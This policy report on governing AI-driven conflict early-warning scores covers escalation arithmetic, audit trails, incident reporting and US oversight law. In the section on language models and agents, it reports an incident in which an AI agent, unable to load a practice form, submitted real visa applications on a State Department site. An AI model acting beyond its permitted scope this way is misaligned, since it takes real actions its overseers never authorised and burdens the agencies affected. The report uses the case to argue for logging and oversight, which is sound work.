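The first rise of 4 points grows to a combined rise of 8, about 5.3 points for A and 2.7 for B. The total depends heavily on how much of each side's rise passes to the other.

| Share of each rise passed on | First four rises, in points | Combined rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Half | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 8 |
| Nine tenths | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.9 | 40 |
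| All | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Never settles |

Real probabilities can't exceed 100%, and governments don't react in fixed proportions, so this arithmetic illustrates the mechanism and does not forecast a crisis. But even a modest reaction can trigger an alert when a score is near the threshold. If A's score starts at 5% and its alert threshold is 10%, the first rise takes the score to 9% and triggers no alert. The later rises take it to 10.3%, and A receives an alert, although B has done nothing since the first rise except respond to A.

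Either side can stop the process by keeping its precautions out of sight or explaining them convincingly. If the Soviet fear in 1983 was as strong as the board believed, the officers stopped the process by making no visible response to the Soviet alert.

Analysts can also estimate how much of a rise in the warning score their own government has caused, if they know what its forces have been doing. Many American officials told the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that they could not match secret American military activity with Soviet moves that might have been reactions to it. A warning team therefore needs a dated list of its own side's exercises, flights and deployments. If commanders consider the list too secret to share widely, a few cleared analysts can compare it with the scores and tell the others which rises to treat with caution.

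### Four complications of using AI in decisions to go to war

A research project at the Australian National University studied how AI might affect a state's decision to use force. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), which introduces some of the project's articles, distinguishes between automated defences that could start a conflict by themselves and systems that advise people, such as those that produce risk scores. It groups the problems into four "complications".

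The first complication is that machines displace human judgement. Governments try to deter each other partly by counting on human fear and restraint, and a machine may miss a signal that a person would understand, such as a warning shot. The second is automation bias, which can also erode leaders' skill and judgement over time. The third is opacity. A state that goes to war has to justify this to its citizens and other countries, and may be unable to do so if it can't explain the model that influenced the decision. Finally, AI can change how organisations work, for better or worse, by redirecting information and disrupting chains of command.

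Many governments have promised to keep a "human in the loop" for decisions on nuclear weapons, meaning a person must make the decision. Erskine and Miller argue that this isn't enough if the person merely endorses an output that nobody can properly check. They also doubt there will be only one loop. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and a president could receive conflicting AI assessments from several of them during a crisis. Conflicting assessments would be confusing, but merging them into one compromise figure could be worse because it would hide the disagreement. It would help the president more to know before the crisis which system had the best record on similar cases.

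The project's articles are mainly theoretical, and Erskine and Miller acknowledge that a growing role for AI in decisions to go to war is still speculative. They also write that language models "always make things up", which is little help in judging a forecaster whose accuracy testers can measure. But the complications of opacity and organisation already apply to ordinary risk scores. Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, which collects the project's policy advice, warns that agencies can build automation bias into their procedures by cutting the time for checks. An agency that buys a system to save time will be tempted to make that cut.

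### Whether faster warning leaves leaders more time or less

In May 2024 China held military exercises around Taiwan shortly after the inauguration of Taiwan's president. Other governments could see the ships and aircraft, but could not tell whether China was sending a political signal, trying to intimidate Taiwan or preparing for war. RSIS uses this case to argue that AI may speed up the detection of military activity much more than the understanding of it. Leaders often need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion, so a faster alert may lead them to act before they know what they are responding to, and their precautions then become part of the crisis.

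The opposing view is that earlier warning gives leaders more time to think. The American handling of the Soviet war scare supports this. Signs of Soviet fear began to appear in the early 1980s, but American intelligence did not write its first estimate on the subject until 1984. An earlier estimate might have given the officers running Able Archer some guidance. In Erskine's report, Karina Vold thinks AI could support memory, attention and planning in a crisis. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes think it could help leaders recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have contributed to it. However, Wheeler and Holmes rely on thought experiments about past crises, not tests with real decision-makers.

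Refusing to use AI, or surrounding it with slow checks, could also do harm. Osonde Osoba, another contributor, describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient rules for responsible AI slow a state's decisions so much that it becomes less able to deter an attack. This is a serious concern when commanders have minutes or hours to decide, but much less so for a score that forecasts twelve months ahead. RSIS also accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous and does not want to slow warning systems.

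Whether an earlier warning gives leaders more time to decide depends largely on when the government starts counting down to a decision. Suppose a conflict will begin on day 60 and an evacuation takes ten days, so leaders must order it by day 50. They have ten days to decide if analysts notice the danger on day 40, and 40 days if a model raises an alert on day 10. But if the rules require a decision within 24 hours of any warning, they have one day in either case.

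In practice nobody knows in advance that the conflict will begin on day 60, so leaders may feel that any day could be the last before it starts. Cheap, reversible steps taken early can relieve some of that pressure. If the government has already updated its plan and chartered aircraft, the evacuation might take three days instead of ten, and ministers can wait a week longer for better evidence. RSIS's argument is therefore strongest in the last days before a possible attack, while the case for earlier warning is stronger when the danger is months away.

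### What senior officials need to learn and hear

Erskine recommends teaching political and military leaders that these systems work by statistical inference, that their outputs are "data-driven guesses" and that leaders remain responsible for using force. Leaders also need to know the cost-loss rule, or they may dismiss every risk below 50%.

Different groups may need different training. The British officials in the CETaS exercise were suspicious of AI findings. The officers Paul Lushenko surveyed at the US Army and Naval War Colleges generally trusted AI, though their trust depended on how people would use and oversee it. Courses for such officers should probably include more examples of convincing scores that turned out to be wrong.

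A briefing should also give leaders more than one explanation of events. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board considered the lack of alternative explanations the critical defect in American assessments of the war scare. It wanted analysts to state each major explanation, estimate how likely it was and judge the risk of wrongly rejecting it. The table applies this method to the board's three explanations of Soviet behaviour, using invented numbers.

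| Explanation | Probability | Damage if wrongly rejected | Probability × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow the American military build-up | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| Exaggeration for use in a Soviet power struggle | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| Genuine fear of an American attack | 15% | 100 | 15 |

The least likely explanation has by far the largest product of probability and damage. Leaders don't have to believe it, but they should avoid steps, such as a large unannounced exercise, that would be disastrous if it were true. The damage figures are judgements, so analysts should show how the result would change if those figures were wrong. The board thought leaders would get such assessments only if they insisted on them.

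A one-page briefing on country X could give the current risk and the usual risk, the rival explanations, any recent moves by the government's own forces, and the proposed response, with its cost and the last date on which it would still be useful. An analyst should present the briefing in person, with a technical expert available.

Officials also need practice. In Erskine's report, Neil Renic suggests using virtual reality to vary the speed of a crisis and observe how the quality of decisions changes. In a simpler exercise, ministers in one room would receive an alert and choose a response. A team in another room would play the rival government, seeing only the visible moves and adjusting its own score. Some groups would have an hour to decide and others two days. If those with an hour move warships and those with two days call the ambassador, the government should build more time into that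 decision.

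## Keeping records and auditing the system

An audit trail is the stored record that lets a reviewer reconstruct a case, from the model version used to the minister's decision. Staff have to store most of it at the time because they can't recover it later. Suppliers correct old data, analysts forget what was on the screen, and after a war starts, people tend to remember being more worried about it than they were.

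### What the audit trail must contain

| Record | What to store | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version number, settings and any prompt | Whether the agency had tested this version |
| Data snapshot | A copy of the inputs as they stood when the model ran | Whether a faulty feed moved the score |
| Score and threshold | Both figures, and who last changed the threshold | Whether the alert followed the rules |
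| What the analyst saw | The screen, the time and the analyst's earlier estimate | Whether the analyst wrote an estimate before seeing the score |
| Overrides | Old and new figures, the reason, the name and the time | Whether the reason was true and known at the time |
| Wording released | The final text, earlier versions of the main judgement and a list of recipients | Whether the caveats survived editing |
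| Decision | The response, the alternatives, the reasons and the cost | Whether the response matched the probability |
| Outcome | What happened, and any measure that may have changed it | Whether the forecast was right |

The times in a record matter as much as its contents. Suppose a desk officer lowered the figure for country X on 2 November, explaining that the government had paid its soldiers' overdue wages. If the first report of the payment arrived on 3 November, the officer must have had some other reason.

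Nobody, including the score owner, should be able to edit an entry in the audit trail. Staff can correct a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. The agency should also keep the trail on a separate system, so that an intruder who alters the live data can't also alter the record of it. Ministers' offices may hold the decision record under tighter restrictions, but a shared case number lets a cleared reviewer match it to the audit trail.

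The software should record everything automatically except people's reasons, since analysts who must fill in eight boxes for every alert will soon paste the same sentence into all of them. The records should include alerts that a duty officer closed and warnings that leaders ignored. Otherwise auditors will see only cases where somebody acted. An agency that wants to pool its results on new wars should keep these records for at least ten years, as the arithmetic below shows.

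### Language models and agents

An ordinary statistical model gives the same score each time the same version is run on the same data, so a reviewer can check an old score by running it again. A language model may give 15% on one run and 30% on the next. If each run has a 30% chance of producing a figure above the alert threshold, an analyst who runs the question five times has an 83% chance of seeing at least one. If the audit trail contains only the run that the analyst kept, a reviewer can't tell whether the alert was typical. The agency should therefore set the number of runs in advance, use the median and store every run.

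Suppliers also withdraw old versions of their models. An agency that holds a copy of the weights should keep the old ones so that it can still run them. An agency that uses a model hosted by the supplier can ask for access to withdrawn versions in its contract, but it should still store the full prompt, the documents the model retrieved and the complete answer, so that a reviewer can follow the case without running the model.

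Agents, AI systems that carry out several steps by themselves, need a longer record. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. An agent that gathers news for a risk score could similarly replace a page it can't open with a less reliable one. The record therefore has to include each search, each page opened and each message to another model. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate in unforeseen ways when one model's output becomes another's input.

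The audit trail should also include the model's written reasons, but only as a record of what the analyst read. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites research in which invented justifications tended to match what users expected and made users more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Three separate audits

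An agency needs separate audits of the model, its use and the decisions that relied on it. Analysts may use an accurate model for countries where nobody tested it, and ministers may ignore the probabilities even when analysts use the model properly. The audit intervals below are suggestions.

| Audit | Who does it | How often | Findings that should lead to suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: accuracy, drift and security | Technical staff who neither built nor chose the system | Automated checks monthly; a full audit yearly and after each new version | Unexplained changes on fixed test cases, or signs that someone altered the data |
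| Use: approved purposes and challenges | Experienced analysts from another office | Every six months | Staff used a score for an unapproved purpose, or missed most planted faults |
| Decisions: what leaders knew and did | Senior reviewers who took no part in the decision | Yearly, and after any costly response | Leaders treated alerts as automatic triggers, or had the threshold changed to suit a decision |

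The suspension should cover only what the finding affects. Altered data is a reason to withdraw the score everywhere. If one office has been putting the score into briefings without approval, the score owner can stop that use and let other uses continue. If ministers have been acting on raw alerts, the agency can remove the dashboard from their offices and keep sending them written assessments.

The model audit also needs a numerical limit. The example system raises about 26 alerts in two years, and at a 25% rate, a new conflict should follow six or seven of them. If that rate still held, the chance of a conflict following two or fewer would be only about 3%. If the count is that low, the institution should at least suspend any use that depends on the 25% figure, unless the government's own actions explain the result.

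To audit how the system is used, reviewers can check a random sample of files. If they find no unapproved use in 60 files, they can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one file in twenty. They should also read the reasons given for overriding or accepting scores, because they can't tell from the override rate alone whether an office that never overrides a score has an excellent model or has stopped checking.

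The audit of decisions compares the response with what leaders knew at the time. Reviewers check whether the minister received the probability and the confidence rating, whether anyone estimated the cost of the response, and whether there was still time to choose a cheaper one. They should ask the same questions about decisions to do nothing.

This work needs staff, and governments often leave oversight posts empty. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's spending watchdog, found that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). An agency with so few auditors should have them concentrate on scores that can reach a minister, and use automated checks for scores that only guide reading lists.

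### Why outcomes alone can't settle an audit

The obvious way to audit a warning system is to count how many wars it caught, but there are too few wars. Suppose a supplier says the system has a recall of 80%, and auditors want to be sure that it isn't really 60%. They accept a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system whose recall is 60%, and want an 80% chance of passing one whose recall is 80%. The number of new conflicts they need is about

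n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 33

The difference between 60% and 80% recall matters because a system with 60% recall misses twice as many wars. The figures 1.645 and 0.84 are the values on the normal curve for the 5% and 80% that the auditors chose. The system passes if it flagged at least 25 of the 33 conflicts. At four new conflicts a year, the auditors would need just over eight years to observe 33, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

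The same shortage of cases limits what models can learn, and CSET concludes that this makes AI less valuable here than traditional intelligence analysis. That conclusion goes too far for a system that only prompts analysts to look at a country, but the shortage is a good reason not to use a short record of successes to justify expensive action.

The count is slow, and successful prevention also makes it misleading. Without prevention, four conflicts would begin in an average year. The example system correctly flags 3.2 of them and raises 9.8 false alerts. The table shows how its record would look if the government prevented some of the flagged conflicts.

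| Share of flagged conflicts prevented | Conflicts that occur | Apparent recall | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 80% | 25% |
| Half | 2.4 | 67% | 12% |
| All | 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

The model is equally good in all three rows. In the last row, where the government makes the best possible use of it, auditors who counted only outcomes would conclude that it had never given a correct warning.

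When a government acts on an alert and no war follows, the alert may have been wrong or the action may have prevented the war. Auditors can't count every false alarm as a war prevented, because then no system could fail. They can start with the alerts after which the government only collected more information, since that alone will not have stopped a war. But governments act on the alerts that worry them most, so the ones that led only to more information-gathering probably carried a lower risk from the start. The share of them followed by war is a cautious estimate of the system's precision, and auditors should report it beside the figure for all alerts.

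### Other evidence on whether the system works

Auditors can get results sooner by scoring many smaller forecasts. If the system also estimates each month whether each of the 200 countries will see a clash with several deaths or declare a state of emergency, it will make 2,400 forecasts a year. If such events happen in 5% of cases, auditors will have 120 events a year and will pass 33 in a little over three months. This is weaker evidence than 120 independent events would be, because a country in turmoil may account for ten of them, so auditors should count results by country as well as by month. They should also choose events that often come before a war, because a system that forecasts clashes well can still forecast wars badly.

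They can also replay past cases by running a new version of the system on the stored snapshots, which hold exactly the data an earlier version had, without suppliers' later corrections. If the new version gives country X 8% where the old one gave 25%, someone has to explain the difference before analysts use the new version. If a language model was trained on text written after the event, a replay can show that its answers have changed but not that it can forecast events.

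Auditors can plant faults to test whether people and software notice them. The agency may already plant faulty scores to train its analysts, but auditors can introduce faults earlier in the process. For example, they can feed last month's data into a copy of the system under this month's date and time how long the integrator takes to notice. ODNI requires staff to get approval from their agency's chief AI officer before using malicious techniques against its AI, even in a test. Auditors who plan to plant false news stories should therefore get this approval first, and keep the stories out of the live system.

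The last kind of evidence is a review of the reasoning. Two reviewers separately read a file with the outcome removed and judge whether the analyst considered the base rate, traced the sources and explained any override. If they often disagree, the criteria are too vague. Reviewers can find careless work this way long before a war reveals it. However, such reviews favour well-argued files, and a language model can write one about anything, so reviewers should open some of the cited sources.

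The analysts and officials Hughes and colleagues interviewed suggested using AI to estimate how accurate past key judgements had been. This could save auditors a lot of reading, because an agency may have thousands of old assessments that nobody has compared with what happened. People would still need to check a sample, particularly of judgements worded so vaguely that they could be counted as either right or wrong.

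### American rules on audits and model registers

ODNI's AI directive requires American intelligence agencies to make their AI, including its hardware, software and data, auditable for performance and compliance with the rules. Each agency must audit its AI periodically, and its staff must be able to review and verify the results. The agency must also test for unexpected shifts in performance, either continuously or at intervals it chooses.

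These clauses require audits but leave the difficult choices to each agency. The directive doesn't set an interval for audits, require auditors to be independent of the team that runs the system, or specify which findings should stop its use. An agency could arguably comply by having the model's builders audit it once every few years. Each agency's own rules should therefore specify the auditor, the dates and the grounds for suspension.

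The directive also creates a register of AI models for the whole intelligence community. Agencies must document every model in it, and other agencies can normally search the entries, though sensitive models may go into separate registers. Agencies must also track each model's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it afterwards. With these records, an agency can check whether it uses a model that a supplier has reported as faulty, and analysts can find out when two apparently independent scores come from the same source.

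A register of models is less useful for checking how people use them. The intelligence community's chief AI officer decides what the entries contain. For a risk score, they should include its owner, approved uses, alert threshold and last audit date. Auditors should also ask for the agency's waivers, because a waiver may be the reason a normal check is missing. Agencies may exempt themselves from minimum risk-management practices if they report this to the chief AI officer within three days.

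Congress has since asked for more detailed standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a Pentagon team that is to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI, including standards for performance and testing. The act also calls for testing standards for common uses of AI in intelligence. Such standards suit translation, where testers can check thousands of sentences against correct answers. With only four new conflicts a year to test against, standards for warning systems will need to specify what other evidence counts.

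### Accreditation and the British assurance market

Officials in the British exercise wanted someone with authority to tell them which models they could rely on. Hughes and colleagues propose a two-level accreditation scheme. A central programme would accredit AI systems that met minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency and had a record of known biases and the steps taken to address them. Teams inside each intelligence or assessment body would then decide whether a system was suitable for a specific problem, and the programme would accredit those teams' procedures too. When the study appeared in April 2024, the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for its AI systems.

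The second level matters more for early warning, because a model can be secure and well documented and still be useless for forecasting coups in Central Asia. An accreditor can't wait eight years to confirm the model's recall, so a certificate would mostly cover the quality of its documentation, its security and how it was tested. Ministers might read the certificate as proof that the forecasts are accurate, much as the West Point cadets gave more weight to advice labelled as extensively tested. It should therefore list the approved uses and expire after a year or when the supplier changes the model.

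Agencies would also need people who can do the checking. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026) examines who does this work now. Karner, Knack and colleagues reviewed public documents and held 15 interviews with people from government and industry between August and October 2025. They use "assurance" to mean the processes for evaluating whether a system does what its makers promise, respects the user's values and is legal, and for communicating the result.

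Research has found that national security organisations carry out most AI assurance themselves and use outside tools only for specialised tasks. They had the necessary skills and adopted AI early, when there were few outside firms to hire. One official thought the sector generally did assurance well. GCHQ has published Bailo, software that stores models together with model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's data, limits and intended use. Each card goes through a technical review and a policy review. An agency could do the same for risk scores by including their approved use in the policy review.

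Interviewees described assurance in defence as "nascent" and "not mature", but with "pockets of excellence". The armed forces have long experience of testing dangerous equipment but lack AI specialists and secure computers, so several interviewees said outside firms were essential. One said colleagues saw assurance as stopping to think about a problem when they could be getting on with delivery.

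Hiring outside firms is difficult, however. Nobody certifies them, so a buyer can't easily tell a good one from a bad one. Because of secrecy, the firms can't see the data or learn the intended uses, and vetting a new firm takes time. Buyers often don't know what evidence to request, and some assume that anything the government has bought must already have passed testing. Interviewees also worried about developers evaluating their own systems.

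One official suggested that the government set the criteria, outside firms test systems against them, and the government then check the results. Early warning suits this arrangement better than many secret activities do, because conflict models rely largely on public data. An outside firm could test a model's forecasts without learning which countries the agency is worried about, while cleared staff audited the agency's use of the model and the related decisions.

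The study usefully describes the market but doesn't measure how good anyone's assurance is. Fifteen interviews can't represent every organisation, and the favourable verdict on national security came from one government official. The project also aimed to find ways to expand the market, which may have drawn attention to gaps that private firms could fill.

### Reviews after a missed event and after a false alarm

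When a war begins without warning, people will ask whether the system has failed. One miss is weak evidence of failure, since the example system misses an average of 0.8 conflicts a year even when it works as tested. The review should start by finding the stage at which the warning was lost. The model may have forecast a different kind of event, or the score may have risen but stayed just below the threshold. A duty officer may have closed the alert, an editor may have softened the wording, or a minister may have read an accurate warning and decided to wait. These cases need different remedies, and changing the model would help in only some of them.

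Reviewers know the outcome, which makes earlier signs look clearer than they were. To limit this, the agency can take five files with similar scores, only one of which came before a war, and remove the outcomes before giving reviewers the files. If the reviewers can't tell which file should have caused more alarm, the analyst probably couldn't have either.

False alarms also need review, but an agency with ten a year can't investigate them all in depth. It could fully review any that led to an evacuation, a movement of forces or other costly action, and a random sample of the rest. The reviewers should ask whether the stated probability was reasonable, whether government action may have prevented the event, and whether an adversary might have planted the evidence. They should also check whether staff withdrew the warning once the danger had passed.

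If an agency investigates only the wars it missed, it will tend to lower the alert threshold after each one. Suppose this raises recall from 80% to 90% but also raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 15%. Alerts rise from 13 to 33 a year, and precision falls from 25% to 11%. The agency correctly warns of one more war every two and a half years and has to examine 50 more alerts in that time. This may be worthwhile, but the agency should decide by weighing the harm from missed wars against the burden of false alarms, rather than by reacting to a recent miss.

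### Reporting incidents

Most faults first appear as something small, such as a date missing from a dashboard. Agencies can learn from these faults only if staff report them before they do damage. Incidents include a score that changes when its inputs have not, an alert that goes to the wrong readers and an agent that opens a site it had no permission to use, but not ordinary false alerts.

CSET recommends that military units have a responsible AI officer, modelled on the safety officers who already handle accident reports. This officer would teach colleagues about the AI they use, record incidents and pass on lessons from elsewhere. The reports would go into a central collection that operators and researchers could search. CSET also recommends publishing some of them, partly because this could help other governments recognise a system failure that might otherwise look like aggression. This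 matters especially for early warning, because an unexplained alert can lead to precautions that other governments can see.

The UK Ministry of Defence has a similar role at a more senior level. Its Responsible AI Senior Officers, who wrote *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), help different parts of the ministry develop their own assurance, according to Karner and colleagues. CSET's officers would work closer to the users, so they would be more likely to hear about the missing date. But a junior officer may hesitate to record a mistake made by their own commander's unit, and needs a second way to report it. ODNI's directive already requires intelligence agencies to have procedures for reporting misuse of AI, with anonymous complaints where appropriate.

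In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives proposed a wider scheme. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, incidents would include unintended harm that a system causes or could foreseeably cause, operation outside approved limits and a material loss of performance. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors who report in good faith would have some protection. Wiley points out that the protection for contractors is limited, because it only rules out contract penalties based on the report alone.

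The definition is broad enough to cover a misleading dashboard, but a "material" loss of performance is hard to establish for a system that forecasts wars, which are rare. The programme also wouldn't cover the CIA, which isn't part of the Pentagon. MeriTalk listed the programme among the technology provisions of the bill the House committee approved. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text the two chambers had negotiated on 8 December. Agencies will need to check whether the final act keeps the programme.

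Suppliers often learn of a fault before their customers do. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report incidents such as stolen model weights within 72 hours. They would also have to confirm every 90 days that the information they had given was still accurate. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem was material, so a company could delay the report by taking longer to decide whether it was. Many makers of risk scores are too small for the bill to cover, but an agency can put similar deadlines into any contract and count them from when the supplier first notices the problem.

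After the visa applications came to light, the White House's AI task force said developers had to disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, it then asked Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, to design the reporting process. Three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents the next day. A report to the White House may not reach an agency's warning team, so the agency should require the supplier to tell the score owner directly.

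### Suspending and retiring a system

The score owner should be able to suspend a score within minutes and investigate afterwards. In the example, the agency would miss on average about one correct alert for every four months without the system, so a short suspension usually does less harm than letting ministers act on corrupted data. Everyone who receives the score should see that it is unavailable. If the map goes blank or keeps showing last week's colours, readers may assume that no alerts means nothing is wrong. During the suspension, analysts can use their own monthly estimates and, for purposes the score owner has approved, the second model that the agency runs in the background.

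Before restoring the score, the agency should find and correct the cause, then rerun the fixed set of test cases. Someone other than the score owner should confirm the result, since the owner may be under pressure from colleagues who want the system back. The agency also has to check which assessments relied on faulty scores and tell their readers.

When an agency approves a score, it should also set the grounds for retiring it permanently, such as two failed audits in a row, the loss of a main data source or a rival that has done better on the same cases for two years. CSET wants commanders to treat every deployment as reversible and to end it when conditions change enough to affect performance. Ending a deployment is easier if analysts have kept the skills to work without the system.

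Before retiring a model, the agency should find out which other systems and allies use its score, because their dashboards may keep showing old figures. It should run the replacement alongside the old model for as long as it can, and tell readers when the switch will happen so that they don't mistake the effect of a new model for a change in the country being scored. Staff should then remove access to the old model, mark it as retired in the register and store its final version with the audit trail.

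When an agency retires a system, its last twelve-month forecasts will still have up to a year to run. Someone should keep recording how they turn out, because they are the only forecasts whose outcomes nobody can have influenced by acting on the same model's later scores. New wars are rare, so the agency should not discard a year of evidence about how well the old system worked.

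## Oversight from outside the agency

An agency's auditors work for its head. They can catch a desk officer who ignored a base rate, but they would struggle to catch the head raising the alert threshold to please a minister, and they have no authority over the minister. Outside overseers, such as inspectors general and parliamentary committees, can question more senior officials. Depending on their powers, they can also compare agencies, protect staff who report wrongdoing, withhold money and tell the public some of what they find.

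### What overseers need

Suppose a committee hears that a country's early-warning score dropped below the alert threshold in the week before a large arms sale to its government. To find out why, the committee needs clearance to see the score, staff who can tell a change in the model from a change in the data, and access to the model, which may run on a supplier's computers. Overseers can't ask about a system they don't know exists, so the law has to require agencies to report new uses.

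Few legislators can judge a calibration test, but they can call on experts who can. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) directs the head of the Government Accountability Office to audit intelligence support for vetting Chinese applicants for student and research visas. A committee could order a similar audit of warning models.

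Overseers' access to suppliers is harder to arrange. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would open a secure test-bed at the National Security Agency where researchers and other federal agencies could test companies' models, but only with the companies' consent. An agency can avoid relying on a supplier's consent by writing its overseers' right of access into the contract.

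### AI duties already in American law

Congress oversees the intelligence agencies mainly through one committee in each chamber, which authorises their budgets. Inspectors general work inside the government but report to both Congress and the head of their agency. The inspector general for the whole intelligence community can follow a problem from one agency to another, which matters when the CIA cites a score that another agency maintains. The Director of National Intelligence can stop such an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain why to the committees. The independence of inspectors general also depends on the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them across the government.

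The main statute on intelligence AI is 50 U.S.C. 3334m. According to the text on congress.wiki, it requires the director to set policies on monitoring models, when to retrain or retire them, and which documents auditors should receive. The policies must also cover how agencies write performance targets into contracts and enforce them. The fiscal 2026 act extended these policies to public models that agencies run in classified environments. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act also tells officials to identify AI systems that one agency could adopt from another. Sharing systems could save money but could also spread one model's errors across several agencies.

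The statute is less useful to a committee that wants to supervise risk scores. Its clause on testing standards doesn't mention forecasting, and no clause requires agencies to tell Congress when they start using AI for something new.

### NSM-25 and the waivers

ODNI's AI directive bases its risk rules on National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024, and on a companion framework. One of the framework's prohibitions applied directly to early warning. Agencies could not circulate analysis based solely on AI output unless they included a notice that let readers recognise this.

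On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance", presumably including the companion framework. It set a deadline of 90 days, or 3 September, for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review.

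ODNI's directive did not automatically lapse with NSM-25, because it also rests on statute and on the director's own authority. Its clauses on audits, labelling and human responsibility can apply on their own. But the directive takes its minimum risk practices from the two documents the president withdrew. If an agency concludes that it no longer has any minimum practices, it has no reason to issue a waiver, and overseers lose the record of which practices it chose to skip. Overseers should ask each agency to list in writing the practices it still treats as compulsory.

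The waivers, which agencies grant themselves, were a weak check even before June. The intelligence community's chief AI officer has to share them with ODNI's civil liberties officer, but the directive doesn't require anyone to send them to Congress. A civil liberties officer has little reason to object when an agency skips an accuracy test on a country's score, since nobody's privacy is at stake. The reports may not even reach anyone, as Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* found it unclear whether anyone now serves as the community's chief AI officer.

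Opinions differ on how much the new memorandum changed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, accuses it of paying only lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who ran the aircraft-recognition experiment described earlier, sees more continuity than change. He approves of making commanders accountable but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry the policy out. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, points out that the new approach brings testing in-house. He wants Congress to put the main safeguards into law and fund independent evaluation. For risk scores, Nguyen's proposal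 is more useful, because a president can withdraw a memorandum in a day.

### The fiscal 2027 intelligence bills

Neither committee's intelligence bill had become law by 8 December 2026. The Senate committee approved its version in May by 14 votes to 3, and the House committee approved its version in the summer. The negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains an intelligence act as Division F. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Negotiators can drop a committee's proposals, as they did last year with the House's reforms of open-source intelligence. Agencies should therefore check Division F before relying on the provisions below.

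Section 603 of the Senate bill would turn Directive 203, the American analytic standards, into law. A director could then add to the standards but not contradict them. Agencies would have to measure how well they follow the standards and use the results to inform Congress. Most products would also need a section explaining their sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives.

That last requirement would not apply to products under 300 words or to those for the President's Daily Brief. A short alert to the president could therefore lack the explanation that a long paper for a junior official would need. A raw score on a dashboard would probably be exempt from all the standards, because the bill covers only products that use several types of intelligence. Another section would repeal parts of an existing law on annual training and reporting about the same standards. The committee describes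 those parts as unnecessary, outdated or duplicative.

Section 705 comes closest to a duty to report new uses. Every 180 days, the committees would receive a classified report on each novel use of AI that an agency was considering for the coming year, including its risks, the tests already done and the tests still needed. But the definition of "novel" covers only a capability missing from the agency's inventory, a use that breaks a restriction in the inventory, or a use that executive policy classes as high-impact. An agency that had listed a risk score, without restrictions, as a tool for directing collection could start putting it into ministerial briefings and argue that this use isn't novel.

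Section 705 also doesn't stop an agency from deploying a system it hasn't reported. The CIA wants to complete most purchases within six months, so it could think of a use just after one report and have the tool running before the next. A better rule for warning would require notice before any score first reaches a minister or triggers a visible response, whether or not the software is new.

Section 703 would have officials study whether agencies should identify intelligence that AI has generated or materially modified. This is weaker than ODNI's directive, which already requires agencies to inform recipients in most cases. The bill is much stricter about targeting, where labels would have to include the model's name, its task and someone who could answer questions. Those details would be just as useful on a risk score. The same section would require policy on AI agents, and the director would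 have to consider rules for logging their actions. It excludes systems that only produce advice, so it would cover an agent that altered files on an agency's network but not a model that only produced a score.

Section 611 of the bill would create a China-Taiwan task force with up to 25 staff, which would develop common indicators of a Chinese attack and coordinate the agencies' analysis. This could prevent duplicated work, but if every agency watches the same indicators, they may all miss the same thing. The task force's first report to Congress would cover its funding, staff and indicators. The bill doesn't require the report to include false alarms or results on past crises, so the committees should ask for those.

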